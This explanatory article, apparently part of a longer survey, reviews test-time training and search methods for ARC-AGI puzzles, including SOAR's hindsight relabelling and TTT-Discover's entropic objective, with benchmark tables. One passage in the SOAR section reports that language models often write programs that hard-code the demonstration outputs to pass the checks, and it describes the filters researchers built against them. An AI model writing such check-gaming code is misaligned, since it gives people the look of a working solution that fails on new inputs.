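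$$z_{\text{new}} = z_{\text{old}} + \alpha\, \frac{\partial S}{\partial z}, \qquad S(z) = \log P_1(z) + \dots + \log P_n(z).$$

Here $P_i(z)$ is the probability the decoder assigns to the correct output of pair $i$, given $z$ and that pair's input, $n$ is the number of pairs, and $\alpha$ is the step size. In the rectangle puzzle, the first average might represent "fill some rectangle in red". Each step then moves $z$ towards values that make the decoder fill the right rectangle in all three pairs. The system applies the best $z$ it has found to the test input.

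The search uses gradients but doesn't change the network's weights, so it counts as fixed-model search by the definition used here. It takes less compute than fine-tuning because the gradients pass through only part of the network. Macfarlane and Bonnet found that the search doubled the network's accuracy on tasks unlike those in its training data. But it can find only rules that the decoder has already learned to carry out, and it can get stuck if the first guess is poor.

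When the network learns to reconstruct one pair's output, the encoder receives only the other pairs, the same precaution as in the method of Akyürek and colleagues. Otherwise the network could copy the answer grid into $z$ and learn nothing about rules.

### Starting from nothing

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, goes the other way and does without pretraining. It starts with a randomly initialised network of 76,000 parameters and trains it on one puzzle, which takes about 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The idea behind it is the minimum description length principle, which prefers the explanation that minimises

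$$L(\text{rule}) + L(\text{grids} \mid \text{rule}),$$

where $L$ is a length in bits. A rule that lists every output cell makes the second term small but the first one large. "Fill the largest rectangle in red" is short and still accounts for the outputs. Searching through all possible programs for the shortest description would take far too long, so CompressARC minimises a differentiable loss that approximates the length. According to Chollet and colleagues, it relies entirely on gradient descent and does no branching search.

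The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters. It keeps a current answer and a hidden state. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the hidden state several times, using the question and the current answer, and then revises the answer. Chollet and colleagues group it with CompressARC as a network that starts from scratch, but it learns from a collection of puzzles rather than a single one. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) describes recurrent models of this kind as trained on ARC data alone.

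Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, similarly trains a small transformer jointly on the public training puzzles and the demonstration pairs of the evaluation puzzles. The model learns a separate vector for each puzzle. Training takes an hour and a half on one graphics card.

| System | What it trains on at test time | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | One puzzle | 20% | 4% |
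| Tiny Recursive Model | ARC puzzles together | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's transformer | ARC puzzles together | 44% | 7% |

So a network can learn a fair number of ARC rules without having read any text. The two systems that learn from many puzzles do better than the one that sees a single puzzle, which suggests that much of the benefit of pretraining is familiarity with the kinds of rules puzzle-makers use. The comparison is loose, since the systems also differ in size and design. Small networks have since improved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

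### When two rules fit the examples

All of these methods assume that a rule which fits the demonstration pairs will also give the right output for the test input. This assumption can fail when more than one rule fits the pairs. Suppose that in A, B and C the rectangle with the largest area also has the longest perimeter. The test input contains a 5-by-6 rectangle, with area 30 and perimeter 22, and a 3-by-9 rectangle, with area 27 and perimeter 24. "Fill the one with the largest area" and "fill the one with the longest perimeter" both fit every demonstration, but the first rule fills the 5-by-6 rectangle and the second fills the 3-by-9.

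Holding out pairs does not reveal the problem, because either rule predicts C perfectly from A and B. The transformations do not reveal it either, because rotating, mirroring and recolouring a rectangle change neither its area nor its perimeter. All 240 training tasks contain the same ambiguity. The model could reach a training loss near zero, give consistent answers under every transformation, and still submit the wrong grid.

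The transformations do affect other ambiguities. Suppose the largest rectangle is also the leftmost in every pair. In the mirrored tasks it is the rightmost, and in some of the rotated ones it is at the top. "Fill the leftmost" then fits only some of the training tasks, while "fill the largest" fits them all, so training favours size. This helps if the puzzle-maker meant size but hurts if they meant position. The transformations add an assumption about which rules are likely, and the demonstrations cannot confirm it.

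Macfarlane and Bonnet point out that if programs can be arbitrarily complex, any set of examples is fitted by some program, which may not be the true one. A solver therefore needs a preference among the rules that fit. CompressARC prefers short descriptions, but "largest area" and "longest perimeter" are about equally short.

Another option is to keep several candidate rules. Case and Danger built AlexNot, a program-search system without neural networks, which they describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It searches for programs that compress the examples well and returns an approximate probability distribution over answers. With such a distribution, a solver can submit the two most probable grids as its two ARC attempts. That would be enough for the rectangles, but if a third rule were plausible, the solver would have to guess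 again.

In ARC, the intended rule is the one people find natural. According to Chollet and colleagues, ARC Prize kept a task in ARC-AGI-2 only if at least two of the people who tried it had solved it. That filter should remove puzzles on which people can't agree, but the examples may still fit other rules. People may agree only because they share a preference that the solver lacks. The solver can learn some of that preference from similar puzzles, which is one reason the synthetic training before deployment matters.

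### Test-time training in the ARC competitions

In the 2024 competition, on ARC-AGI-1, a team called the ARChitects won with 53.5% on the private tasks. MindsAI scored 55.5% but did not release its code and so could not win. The 2025 competition used the harder ARC-AGI-2, and scores were much lower:

| Place in 2025 | Team | Score | Main ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NVARC | 24.03% | Test-time training, large amounts of synthetic data |
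| 2 | The ARChitects | 16.53% | A diffusion language model that refines its own output |
| 3 | MindsAI | 12.64% | Test-time training, transformations, voting |
| 4 | Lonnie | 6.67% | – |

Chollet and colleagues credit test-time training with the top scores in both years. NVARC built on the ARChitects' 2024 system and, according to NVIDIA, used a model with 4 billion parameters. But a winning entry has many parts, and its score does not show how much each one contributed. An ablation of a later system, the 48-million-parameter solver described in *ARCANA* (2026), gives some idea of how much test-time training contributes. The full solver scores 32.5% on ARC-AGI-2. It scores 7.5 points lower without its test-time adapter and 10.8 points lower without another component.

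Test-time training led only among cheap systems that ran offline. NVARC spent about $0.20 per task. By the end of 2025, the company Poetiq had reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2, at $31 per task, by having Gemini 3 Pro, a commercial model with fixed weights, repeatedly refine its answers. Chollet and colleagues verified that the same model scored 31% without the refinement.

### Where the benchmarks stand in late 2026

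ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 no longer separate the best models. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, with the strongest models from Google and Anthropic at most two points behind. Offline systems have nearly caught up. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, and that four teams passed 85%, the Grand Prize threshold given in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025).

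Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and "test-time adaptation". That phrase can mean weight updates or search, so it does not establish whether Chen's system trained on the tasks it had to solve.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, whose design is clearer. It reports 87.22% on the public leaderboard with a 176-billion-parameter Qwen model, compressed to fit the competition's hardware. Several agents independently write and test programs for the transformation, and another inspects the results and revises the output grids. One of the selected submissions uses weights improved by reinforcement learning, but it loads them at start-up, and the agents learn from each task through their programs and revisions.

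ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, requires a different kind of adaptation. The solver enters a game without instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions it needs compared with first-time human players. Frieder states that no weights are trained on its test games. The agents write confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files, which they can consult after earlier material has dropped out of the prompt.

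Such methods can greatly raise a model's score without changing its weights. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model write each game's mechanism as a program, check the program against the moves observed so far, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% in ARC Prize's own test. Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games with more reasoning and kept the better result, which raises their figure somewhat.

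The best results on the hidden games also depend on what the model can carry forward. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% when its provider's software keeps its reasoning from one move to the next, but 70.3% in the standard set-up ARC Prize uses to compare companies. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, as ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 leads in that set-up with 81.2%.

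## Training on the search's own failed programs

A model that predicts output grids can start training as soon as it receives a puzzle, because the demonstration pairs are examples of what it has to produce. A model that solves the puzzle by writing a program has no such examples, because the pairs show what the program should output but not the program itself. It has to generate its own programs to train on, and on a hard puzzle nearly all of them are wrong.

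SOAR, described in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025), turns these wrong programs into training data. It alternates between searching for programs and fine-tuning the model on what the search produced. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer ran it on ARC-AGI-1 with five open models of 7 to 123 billion parameters. With one attempt per task, these models solved only 1% to 2.5% of the 400 public evaluation tasks.

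### How SOAR searches

For each task, the model first writes 3,000 Python programs independently. SOAR runs each one on the demonstration inputs and records its accuracy, the share of demonstration pairs it reproduces. It also runs each program on the test input and keeps the resulting grid.

The system then spends another 3,000 attempts on refinement. Each prompt contains a failed program, the grids it produced and the grids it should have produced, and the model writes a repaired version. SOAR uses Thompson sampling to choose which program to refine, because always refining the most accurate one could waste hundreds of attempts on a flaw that the model can't fix. It draws a random score for each program from a distribution that depends on the program's accuracy, with a bonus for exploration, and refines the program with the highest score. It usually chooses a program that reproduces two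 of three pairs, but occasionally chooses one that reproduces none. Each repaired program joins the pool and can be repaired again.

A vote then chooses the two grids to submit. SOAR groups the programs by the grid they produce for the test input and adds up the accuracies in each group:

$$V(y) = \sum_{f:\; f(x_{\text{test}})=y} a(f),$$

where $a(f)$ is the accuracy of program $f$. The appendix gives a different formula, $V(y) = n(y) + 1000\,\bar a(y)$, where $n(y)$ is the number of programs in the group and $\bar a(y)$ is their mean accuracy. The two can disagree. Suppose 500 programs that each reproduce one of three pairs agree on one grid, while a single program that reproduces all three pairs gives another. The sum favours the first grid by 167 to 1, but the appendix's formula favours the second by 1,001 to 833.

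Either way, a program that merely stores the demonstration outputs can receive full weight. Pourcel and colleagues show one that uses the input's dimensions to choose which stored grid to return. They suggest discarding any program whose code contains the grid it outputs. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis's account of a three-month attempt to extend SOAR to ARC-AGI-2, puts the share of such programs at roughly 5–20%. A simple text filter missed some of them, such as those that stored the output in separate blocks, so the team trained a small classifier to find them. The team reduced these programs' weight in the vote rather than discarding them, because they are occasionally right.

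### Turning a failure into a correct example

Suppose the puzzle's rule is to rotate the grid a quarter turn clockwise, and the model writes a program that mirrors it from left to right. For one of the demonstration inputs, the correct output and the program's output are

$$x=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad y=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad f(x)=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\4&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

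Hindsight relabelling keeps the input grids but replaces each correct output $y$ with the failed program's output $\hat y = f(x)$. The result is a mirroring task that the program solves by construction. The Python interpreter computes the new outputs, so relabelling doesn't require the answer to the original puzzle.

SOAR then fine-tunes the model to write the program when it sees the relabelled task, by minimising

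$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta\big(f \mid x_{\text{train}},\, \hat y_{\text{train}},\, x_{\text{test}}\big)\right],$$

where $x_{\text{train}}$ and $\hat y_{\text{train}}$ are the demonstration inputs and their new outputs. The update makes the mirroring program more likely when the prompt shows mirrored grids. It doesn't teach the model that mirroring is the answer to the rotation puzzle, as training on a wrong label would. The model gets practice in recognising a transformation from its results and writing code for it. Whether that practice brings it closer to the rotation program is a separate matter, and the loss does not measure it.

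Relabelling also does not exclude programs that return stored grids as answers. Such a program correctly solves its own relabelled task, so unless a filter removes it, training on it teaches the model to write more such programs.

Relabelling 6,000 programs for each of the 400 public training tasks yields 2.4 million examples. Pourcel and colleagues keep at most 50 per task, taking the 25 programs that solved the most pairs and, for variety, the 25 that solved the fewest.

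Refinement needs different data. The model learns to turn a failed program $f$ into a repaired one $f^+$, with the loss

$$-\log P_\theta\big(f^+ \mid f,\, x_{\text{train}},\, y_{\text{train}},\, \hat y_{\text{train}},\, x_{\text{test}}\big).$$

Here the correct outputs $y_{\text{train}}$ stay in the prompt, and SOAR uses only repairs that solved the original task. It keeps up to 50 per task, balanced between repairs of nearly right programs and repairs of entirely wrong ones. Learning both skills together worked best. Search with the 14-billion-parameter model solved 34.8% of the training tasks before fine-tuning and 44.4% after joint fine-tuning. Each round fine-tunes the original model afresh instead of continuing from the previous adapter, so only the collected programs carry over.

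### What changes without the answers

On the training tasks, SOAR can use the correct test outputs to rank programs and identify successful repairs. It can't use them on the evaluation tasks, so at test time it ranks programs only by their accuracy on the demonstration pairs and then relabels them as before.

The appendix describes a second signal, the vote. When SOAR picks the better programs for training, it allocates places to groups of programs by their weight in the vote, so a grid that many accurate programs agree on contributes more training examples. If the group is wrong, relabelling still makes each example internally correct, but the model trains more on the wrong kind of transformation.

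Test-time training covers only writing new programs. Pourcel and colleagues leave refinement for future work, though they think relabelling could be adapted to it. Training only on writing may make the model worse at refining. When they fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter model only to write programs and then used it only for refinement, the search solved 32.9% of training tasks, compared with 34.8% when the original model did the refining. The loss may be smaller in the test-time rounds, because they start from a model that has learned both skills.

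### How much each stage adds

The table gives the percentage of the 400 evaluation tasks solved after each stage. The middle column is for models trained on programs for the training tasks, before any training on the evaluation tasks.

| Model | Search alone | After training on other tasks | After two test-time rounds | Test-time gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 7B | 14.25 | 33.0 | 36.25 | 3.3 |
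| Qwen-2.5-Coder 14B | 19.87 | 39.1 | 42.75 | 3.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 32B | 25.25 | 41.1 | 44.38 | 3.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 25.62 | 39.8 | 44.88 | 5.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 (123B) | 26.25 | 40.1 | 45.50 | 5.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on tasks with known answers. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that step accounts for about 19 of the 22 points gained. Test-time training accounts for 15% to 28% of the total gain, depending on the model.

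The scores in the middle column also depend partly on the other models. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 19.9% when it trained only on programs from its own searches, and 33.0% when it trained on a selection of programs from all five models and all earlier rounds. Some of this gain looks like a small model learning from larger ones, but Mistral Large, the largest of the five, also rose from 28.5% to 40.1%. The variety of the programs therefore seems to matter as well as the strength of the models that wrote them, although the pooled data also came from more rounds. Pourcel and colleagues stress that SOAR learns from its own attempts, which is more true of the five models as a group than of any one of them.

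The headline score of 52% (208 tasks) comes from pooling the final programs of all five models, up to 30,000 per task, and holding one vote. The best single model solves 182 tasks. The "oracle" score of 57.25% (229 tasks) measures coverage, counting a task as solved if any program in the pool produces the correct grid. A better vote could therefore solve at most 21 more tasks, because no program in the pool produces the correct grid for the remaining 171.

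According to the project page for *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, the pooled models solved 80% of the training tasks, where known answers guided the selection of programs.

### Better weights or more attempts?

Pourcel and colleagues argue that training is necessary because search with a fixed model eventually levels off. In their experiment, the original 7-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts. But the search ended at 6,000, so a slow rise would be hard to see. They also note that search usually improves with the logarithm of the budget. If every doubling of the budget added two points, the last 800 attempts would add only 0.4 points, or fewer than two tasks. The levelling off also occurs during refinement, which starts after 3,000 attempts, so it may reflect the model's limited ability to repair programs.

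A better test gives the fixed model as much computation as the trained one. An appendix reports such a test for the 7-billion-parameter model after one round of training. The original model made 6,000 attempts per task to collect training data, and the trained model then made another 6,000. The fixed model made 12,600, which is the same total plus 5% for the computation used in fine-tuning. The trained model did far better. The 5% counts each training example once, although training made three passes over the data, but raising it to 15% would hardly change the comparison.

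The larger problem is that Pourcel and colleagues cite the check to support a claim about the evaluation tasks, but according to its caption, the plot shows results on the training tasks. The model had already learned from programs for those tasks that were selected with the correct answers. The check also examines a round of ordinary training, not test-time training.

The model searches every evaluation task to collect programs before the first test-time round, then searches again after each of the two rounds. This makes up to 18,000 attempts per task in total, but Pourcel and colleagues list the final scores at 6,000 attempts. The natural control is to give the model from the middle column 18,000 attempts with no further training. The gain is only three to five points, so the additional attempts could account for much of it.

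Trelis makes a related criticism that SOAR's scaling curves make the gain from test-time training look larger than it is. With 32 attempts per task, Mistral Large scores 26% before training and about 41% after one round, but the training data for that round came from 6,000 attempts per task. The gain over the untrained model at its full budget is much smaller. Trelis concludes that test-time training makes rare correct programs more common, which raises pass@1 but barely changes pass@1000. A solver that has already found a rare correct program can submit its output, so it gains little from learning to write that program more often.

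Barbadillo (2025), in *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge*, compared the two approaches using the same number of programs for each. Each run started from BARC's program-writing model and wrote 512 programs for each of the 400 evaluation tasks. With training, the system relabelled every program that returned a valid grid and fine-tuned a separate model for each task.

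| Schedule | Tasks with a correct program |
|---|---|
| 512 programs, no training | 23.3% |
| 256 programs, training, 256 more | 26.0% |
| 128 programs, then three rounds of training and 128 more | 28.3% |

Barbadillo ran the untrained baseline three times to see how much it varied, and the trained runs scored higher than it only after their first update. This is more direct evidence for test-time training than SOAR provides, but the scores measure coverage, not submitted answers.

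Methods that write the same number of programs can also use different amounts of computation. Barbadillo's lab note *Iteration 23. All in with test-time training with BARC induction model* (2025) describes a smaller test with 128 programs per task. One round of training raised the score from 16.9% to 18.25% at the best of five learning rates, but two of the other rates lowered it. The run took about 31,000 seconds, compared with 5,300 for the baseline without training. In 31,000 seconds, the baseline could have written more than 512 programs per task and scored about 23%. Much of the extra time was overhead, and Barbadillo estimated that an efficient version would need 12,000 seconds. In that time the baseline could have written about 290 programs per task, and it would probably still have scored higher.

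An earlier note, *Iteration 22. Test-time Training with BARC induction model* (2025), tests whether training lets a model solve tasks that sampling alone would not. Barbadillo relabelled eight programs from each evaluation task, trained one model on all of them, and sampled 512 new programs per task. The number of tasks solved rose from 89 to 117, including 29 that the original model had not solved. To measure how hard these 29 were, Barbadillo drew more than 6,000 programs per task from the original model. It would have needed more than 1,024 attempts on average for 72% of them, and it never solved 17% (about five tasks).

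Extra attempts could plausibly explain about eight of the new solutions, but the other 21 are harder to explain that way. Some of those may still be luck, since a second batch from the original model would also find a few rare solutions. Still, the result is evidence against the view that training only repeats what the search has already found.

### The loss of diversity

A large search helps only if its attempts differ, and fine-tuning a model on its own programs makes those attempts more alike. The same lab note records what happened as training went on.

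| Training steps | Correct programs | Tasks solved | Programs with a valid grid | Distinct grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 22.25% | 71% | 44% |
| 200 | 2.6% | 25.25% | 78% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 3.4% | 29.25% | 80% | 43% |
| 2,000 | 3.6% | 27.0% | 83% | 40% |

Between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, the average program kept getting better, but the number of tasks solved fell by nine. The model was producing more correct programs for fewer tasks. Over the whole run, the share of valid grids that were distinct fell from 62% to 49%. The drop in tasks solved is small and comes from one run, so the exact turning point is uncertain.

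Pourcel and colleagues measured the diversity of the programs as the average distance between embeddings of their code. On the training tasks that SOAR solved, diversity fell steadily each round, which does little harm once the system has the answer. On unsolved tasks, it dropped after the first round and then held steady. They suggest that relabelling helps preserve diversity, since it turns every failed program into a different task, but they think the remaining diversity is too low to sustain progress. Programs with different code can still produce the same wrong grid, so this measure may overstate how widely the search explores.

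Asking a model for variety doesn't easily produce it. When Barbadillo showed a small model its earlier programs and asked for something new, the model often copied the code in the prompt. Pooling programs from different models works better, which helps to explain SOAR's jump to 52%.

### What relabelling itself contributes

The experiments above compare training with no training, so they don't show whether training on failed programs helps beyond training on successful ones. Pourcel and colleagues tested this on the training tasks with the 14-billion-parameter model, using 3,000 sampled programs per task and no refinement.

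| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 29.3% |
| Correct programs only | 34.7% |
| Relabelled, chosen at random | 32.4% |
| Relabelled, 50 best | 34.3% |
| Relabelled, 25 best and 25 worst | 36.5% |

A model trained on the chosen mixture solves about seven more tasks than one trained on correct programs alone, while one trained on a random selection of relabelled programs does worse than both. Relabelling seems to help modestly here, provided the programs are selected carefully.

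The effect was larger in *CodeIt* (Butt, Manczak and colleagues, 2024), the system that SOAR builds on. CodeIt trained a language model with only 220 million parameters to write programs in a language designed for ARC, starting with 400 human-written solutions to the training tasks and thousands of random variations on them. In each of 100 rounds, the model wrote up to 24 programs for every evaluation task. CodeIt ran and relabelled these programs, stored them in a buffer, and continued training the model on samples from the buffer, giving priority to programs that reproduced more of the real demonstration outputs.

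CodeIt solved 59 of the 400 evaluation tasks, with three attempts at each. When it kept only programs that reproduced every demonstration pair, it solved 42 and stopped improving after about 30 rounds. Randomly changing existing programs, without a language model, also solved 42. CodeIt's model rarely found a correct program, so discarding failures left it with little to learn from. SOAR's larger models find many more correct programs, which may be why relabelling helps SOAR less.

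The priority rule reduced forgetting. Without it, CodeIt still found solutions to 58 tasks over the whole run, but the final model could solve only 38 by itself, compared with 49 when the rule was used. The buffer had kept solutions that the model could no longer produce.

Barbadillo's toy experiments show that, under good conditions, relabelling can help a model produce much more complex drawings than those it first trained on. The model learned to write code for drawings with up to five points, lines or rectangles. Barbadillo then gave it a target with 25 coloured squares, which the original model seemed unlikely to match however many times it was sampled. After repeated rounds of drawing, relabelling and training, the model reproduced the target exactly, and it later managed drawings with more than 100 elements. The method worked even when the system did not sort the attempts by closeness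 to the target.

Drawing suits the method because a failed attempt that draws six squares is useful practice for drawing seven. Failed ARC programs are often not useful in this way. Trelis inspected programs that got every pair wrong and found that the tasks they did solve seldom resembled ARC puzzles. The team also compared training on correct programs only with training on two mixtures that included failures, and neither mixture did clearly better than correct programs alone. The comparison was noisy, and many tasks had no correct programs, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit from including failures.

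### Failure on ARC-AGI-2

These methods need a search that comes reasonably close to a solution, and on ARC-AGI-2 it mostly did not. BARC's model solved 0.8% of the public evaluation tasks with 512 programs per task. Barbadillo's combination of search and training solved none of the private tasks. His best leaderboard score, 11.94%, came from an adapted version of the ARChitects' 2024 system, which predicts grids and trains directly on the demonstration pairs. In 2024, training on these pairs, which come from the target problem itself, had raised Barbadillo's score from 11% to 33%. Relabelled programs, which give tasks that are at best similar to the target problem, added only five points.

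Barbadillo blames a weak starting model and a search that made only independent attempts. Refining earlier programs might have helped, but BARC's model could not do it. Training the model to repair its own programs raised the share of tasks solved only from 16.3% to 17.8%. Reinforcement learning before deployment raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-1 from 22.3% to 27%, but every run eventually collapsed into repetition or gibberish.

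Trelis had the same shortage of good programs. Even with much stronger commercial models, the team found fully correct programs for only 8 of the 120 public evaluation tasks. Its best result on the semi-private tasks was 1.67%, from a compressed copy of SOAR's 14-billion-parameter model with 64 attempts and 32 refinements per task. The team dropped test-time training from its entry because it expected further sampling to improve results more within 12 hours.

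Other program-search systems have done better with stronger models whose weights stay fixed. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists Jeremy Berman's system at 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, and Eric Pang's at 77.1% and 26.0%. Both systems repeatedly generate and revise candidate programs, and Berman's writes them in ordinary language. Pang's system carries experience from task to task in a library of 538 programs, which reduced calls to the language model from 36 to 10 per task.

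*Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) departs further from SOAR by using the language model only to write the initial programs. A genetic algorithm then changes and recombines them in a restricted programming language where no change can cause a crash.

Relabelling is also used on other problems. *AgentHER* (2026) applies it to failed runs of language-model agents. If an agent was supposed to find the cheapest hotel in a city but found the most central one, the system can rewrite the goal to match. No interpreter can check that the run achieves the new goal, so two language models must each judge with enough confidence that it does. The label is therefore not guaranteed to be correct, and if both models make the same mistake, a wrong label can enter the training data.

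Pourcel and colleagues suggest that systems such as AlphaEvolve, which search with a fixed model, could also learn from their own attempts. But they tested SOAR only on ARC, where a program either reproduces a grid or does not.

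## Reinforcement learning against an exact score

Unlike ARC puzzles, many problems in mathematics and engineering have solutions that vary in quality. For example, anyone can time a program on a given graphics processor and compare it with the current record, even though the fastest possible program is unknown. A scorer gives every valid attempt a number, which serves as the training signal. The goal is to find an attempt that scores better than any before it.

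Erdős's minimum overlap problem, from 1955, is an example. The goal is to split the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two equal-sized sets, $A$ and $B$, with the smallest possible overlap. The overlap is the number of times the most common difference $a-b$ occurs between a member of $A$ and a member of $B$. For the numbers 1 to 4, the split {1, 2} and {3, 4} produces the difference −2 twice, so its overlap is 2. The split {1, 4} and {2, 3} produces four different differences, so its overlap is 1.

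As $n$ grows, the smallest possible overlap divided by $n$ approaches a constant whose exact value nobody knows. Mathematicians bound it from above with step functions, which describe what share of the numbers in each part of the range belongs to $A$. Every valid step function gives an upper bound that a short program can compute. The scorer can therefore rank two candidates exactly without knowing the constant.

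AlphaEvolve worked on such problems with fixed Gemini models. It used hand-designed rules, modelled on evolution, to choose which past attempts to include in the next prompt. In 2025 AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound on Erdős's constant from 0.380927 to 0.380924. TTT-Discover, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, also reuses past attempts, but it trains the model on them as well.

### Why the average is the wrong target

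Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, which suits a model that people will use repeatedly. In test-time training against an exact score, people need only one excellent solution and can discard the model afterwards.

Suppose one model always writes a program that runs in 2,000 microseconds. Another writes broken programs 99.9% of the time, but the rest of its programs run in 1,100 microseconds. If the reward is the inverse of the running time, and zero for a broken program, the first model's average reward is about 550 times higher. Yet within 25,600 attempts the second model is almost certain to produce an 1,100-microsecond program, which the first never will. Training for the average reward would move a model away from the behaviour that produces the fastest program.

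Yuksekgonul and colleagues point to two further problems. If every attempt starts from scratch, the model can only reach solutions it can write in a single attempt. A model that learns to collect safe rewards also stops taking the risks that might lead to something new. TTT-Discover addresses these problems by changing where attempts start and how much weight each one gets in training.

### Choosing a starting point

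TTT-Discover keeps a buffer of earlier solutions. At each step it picks eight of them and asks the model for 64 improved versions of each. It scores every solution $s$ in the buffer with a rule adapted from PUCT, the formula that guided the search in DeepMind's AlphaZero game player:

$$\text{score}(s) = Q(s) + c\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}.$$

$Q(s)$ is the best reward that any attempt starting from $s$ has achieved, or the reward of $s$ itself if the system has not yet started from it. $R_{\max}-R_{\min}$ is the range of rewards in the buffer, and $P(s)$ is larger for solutions that rank higher. $T$ counts all the starting points used so far, and $n(s)$ counts how often the system has started from $s$ or its descendants. The constant $c$ is 1.

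AlphaZero uses the mean result for $Q$, and TTT-Discover uses the maximum. Suppose 63 of the 64 attempts from one starting point earn 0.5 and one earns 1.2, while all 64 attempts from another earn 0.8. The second starting point has the higher mean, 0.80 to 0.51, but the first has the higher maximum because it has already led to a better result.

The second term favours solutions the system has rarely started from. With 400 solutions in the buffer and 200 earlier starts, it gives the top-ranked solution a bonus of about 7% of the reward range if the system has never started from it, and less than 1% if the system has started from it nine times. The system also never picks a solution and one of its ancestors or descendants in the same step, so the eight groups explore different lines.

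### The entropic objective

For attempts $a$ from a starting point $s$, TTT-Discover replaces the expected reward with

$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[e^{\beta R(s,a)}\big]\Big].$$

The exponential makes high rewards count far more than ordinary ones. As $\beta$ approaches zero, maximising $J_\beta$ becomes equivalent to maximising the average, and as $\beta$ grows, the best attempt dominates. In the gradient, each attempt has the weight

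$$w(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(s,a)}}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R(s,a)}\big]},$$

and its advantage is $w(a)-1$, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model.

With $\beta = 2$, four attempts with rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1 have exponentials of 1, 1, 1 and 7.39, with a mean of 2.60. Dividing by the mean gives each failure a weight of about 0.38 and the success 2.85, and subtracting 1 gives advantages of −0.62 and +1.85. GRPO would give −0.58 and +1.73, so the entropic objective changes little in a pass-or-fail group like this one.

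The difference appears when rewards are graded. The next table compares the advantages for rewards of 0, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, with $\beta$ set by TTT-Discover's rule.

| Reward | GRPO | Entropic objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.70 | −1.00 |
| 0.8 | +0.32 | −0.79 |
| 0.9 | +0.57 | −0.20 |
| 1.0 | +0.82 | +1.99 |

GRPO reinforces the three attempts that score above average, whereas the entropic objective reinforces only the best one and makes the other two less likely. The actual implementation compares each attempt with the mean of the others, which further increases the best attempt's advantage.

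A fixed $\beta$ does not work for a whole run. Improvements become tiny late in training. If the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.01, then $\beta=2$ gives advantages of only −0.005 and +0.015, and learning almost stops. A $\beta$ large enough for late training would let a few lucky attempts dominate the early updates. TTT-Discover therefore chooses $\beta$ separately for each group, so that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weighted attempts and an even weighting equals $\ln 2$. This keeps the weights as concentrated as if they were spread evenly over half of the group, whatever the scale of the rewards.

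### Results

Yuksekgonul and colleagues applied the method to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, taking one gradient step on each batch of 512 rollouts. They kept nearly all settings the same across problems and reported every problem they tried. As a control, they drew 25,600 independent samples from the unchanged model, as many as in a full $500 run, and kept the best.

| Problem | Best human | Earlier AI | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
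|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation bound (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation bound (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel on H100, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| TriMul kernel on A100, microseconds (lower) | 4,532 | – | 9,220 | 2,198 |
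| MLA kernel on MI300X, microseconds (lower) | 1,654 | – | 2,286 | 1,669 |
| AtCoder contest 39, points (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder contest 58, million points (higher) | 847.67 | 848.37 | 772.43 | 848.41 |
| Denoising single-cell data (higher) | 0.64 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The autocorrelation problems concern a non-negative function convolved with itself. The goal in the first is to make the peak of the result as low as possible, and in the second to make the result as nearly flat as possible. A kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processor. TriMul is an operation used in AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, and MLA is part of DeepSeek's language models. AtCoder runs programming contests on optimisation problems.

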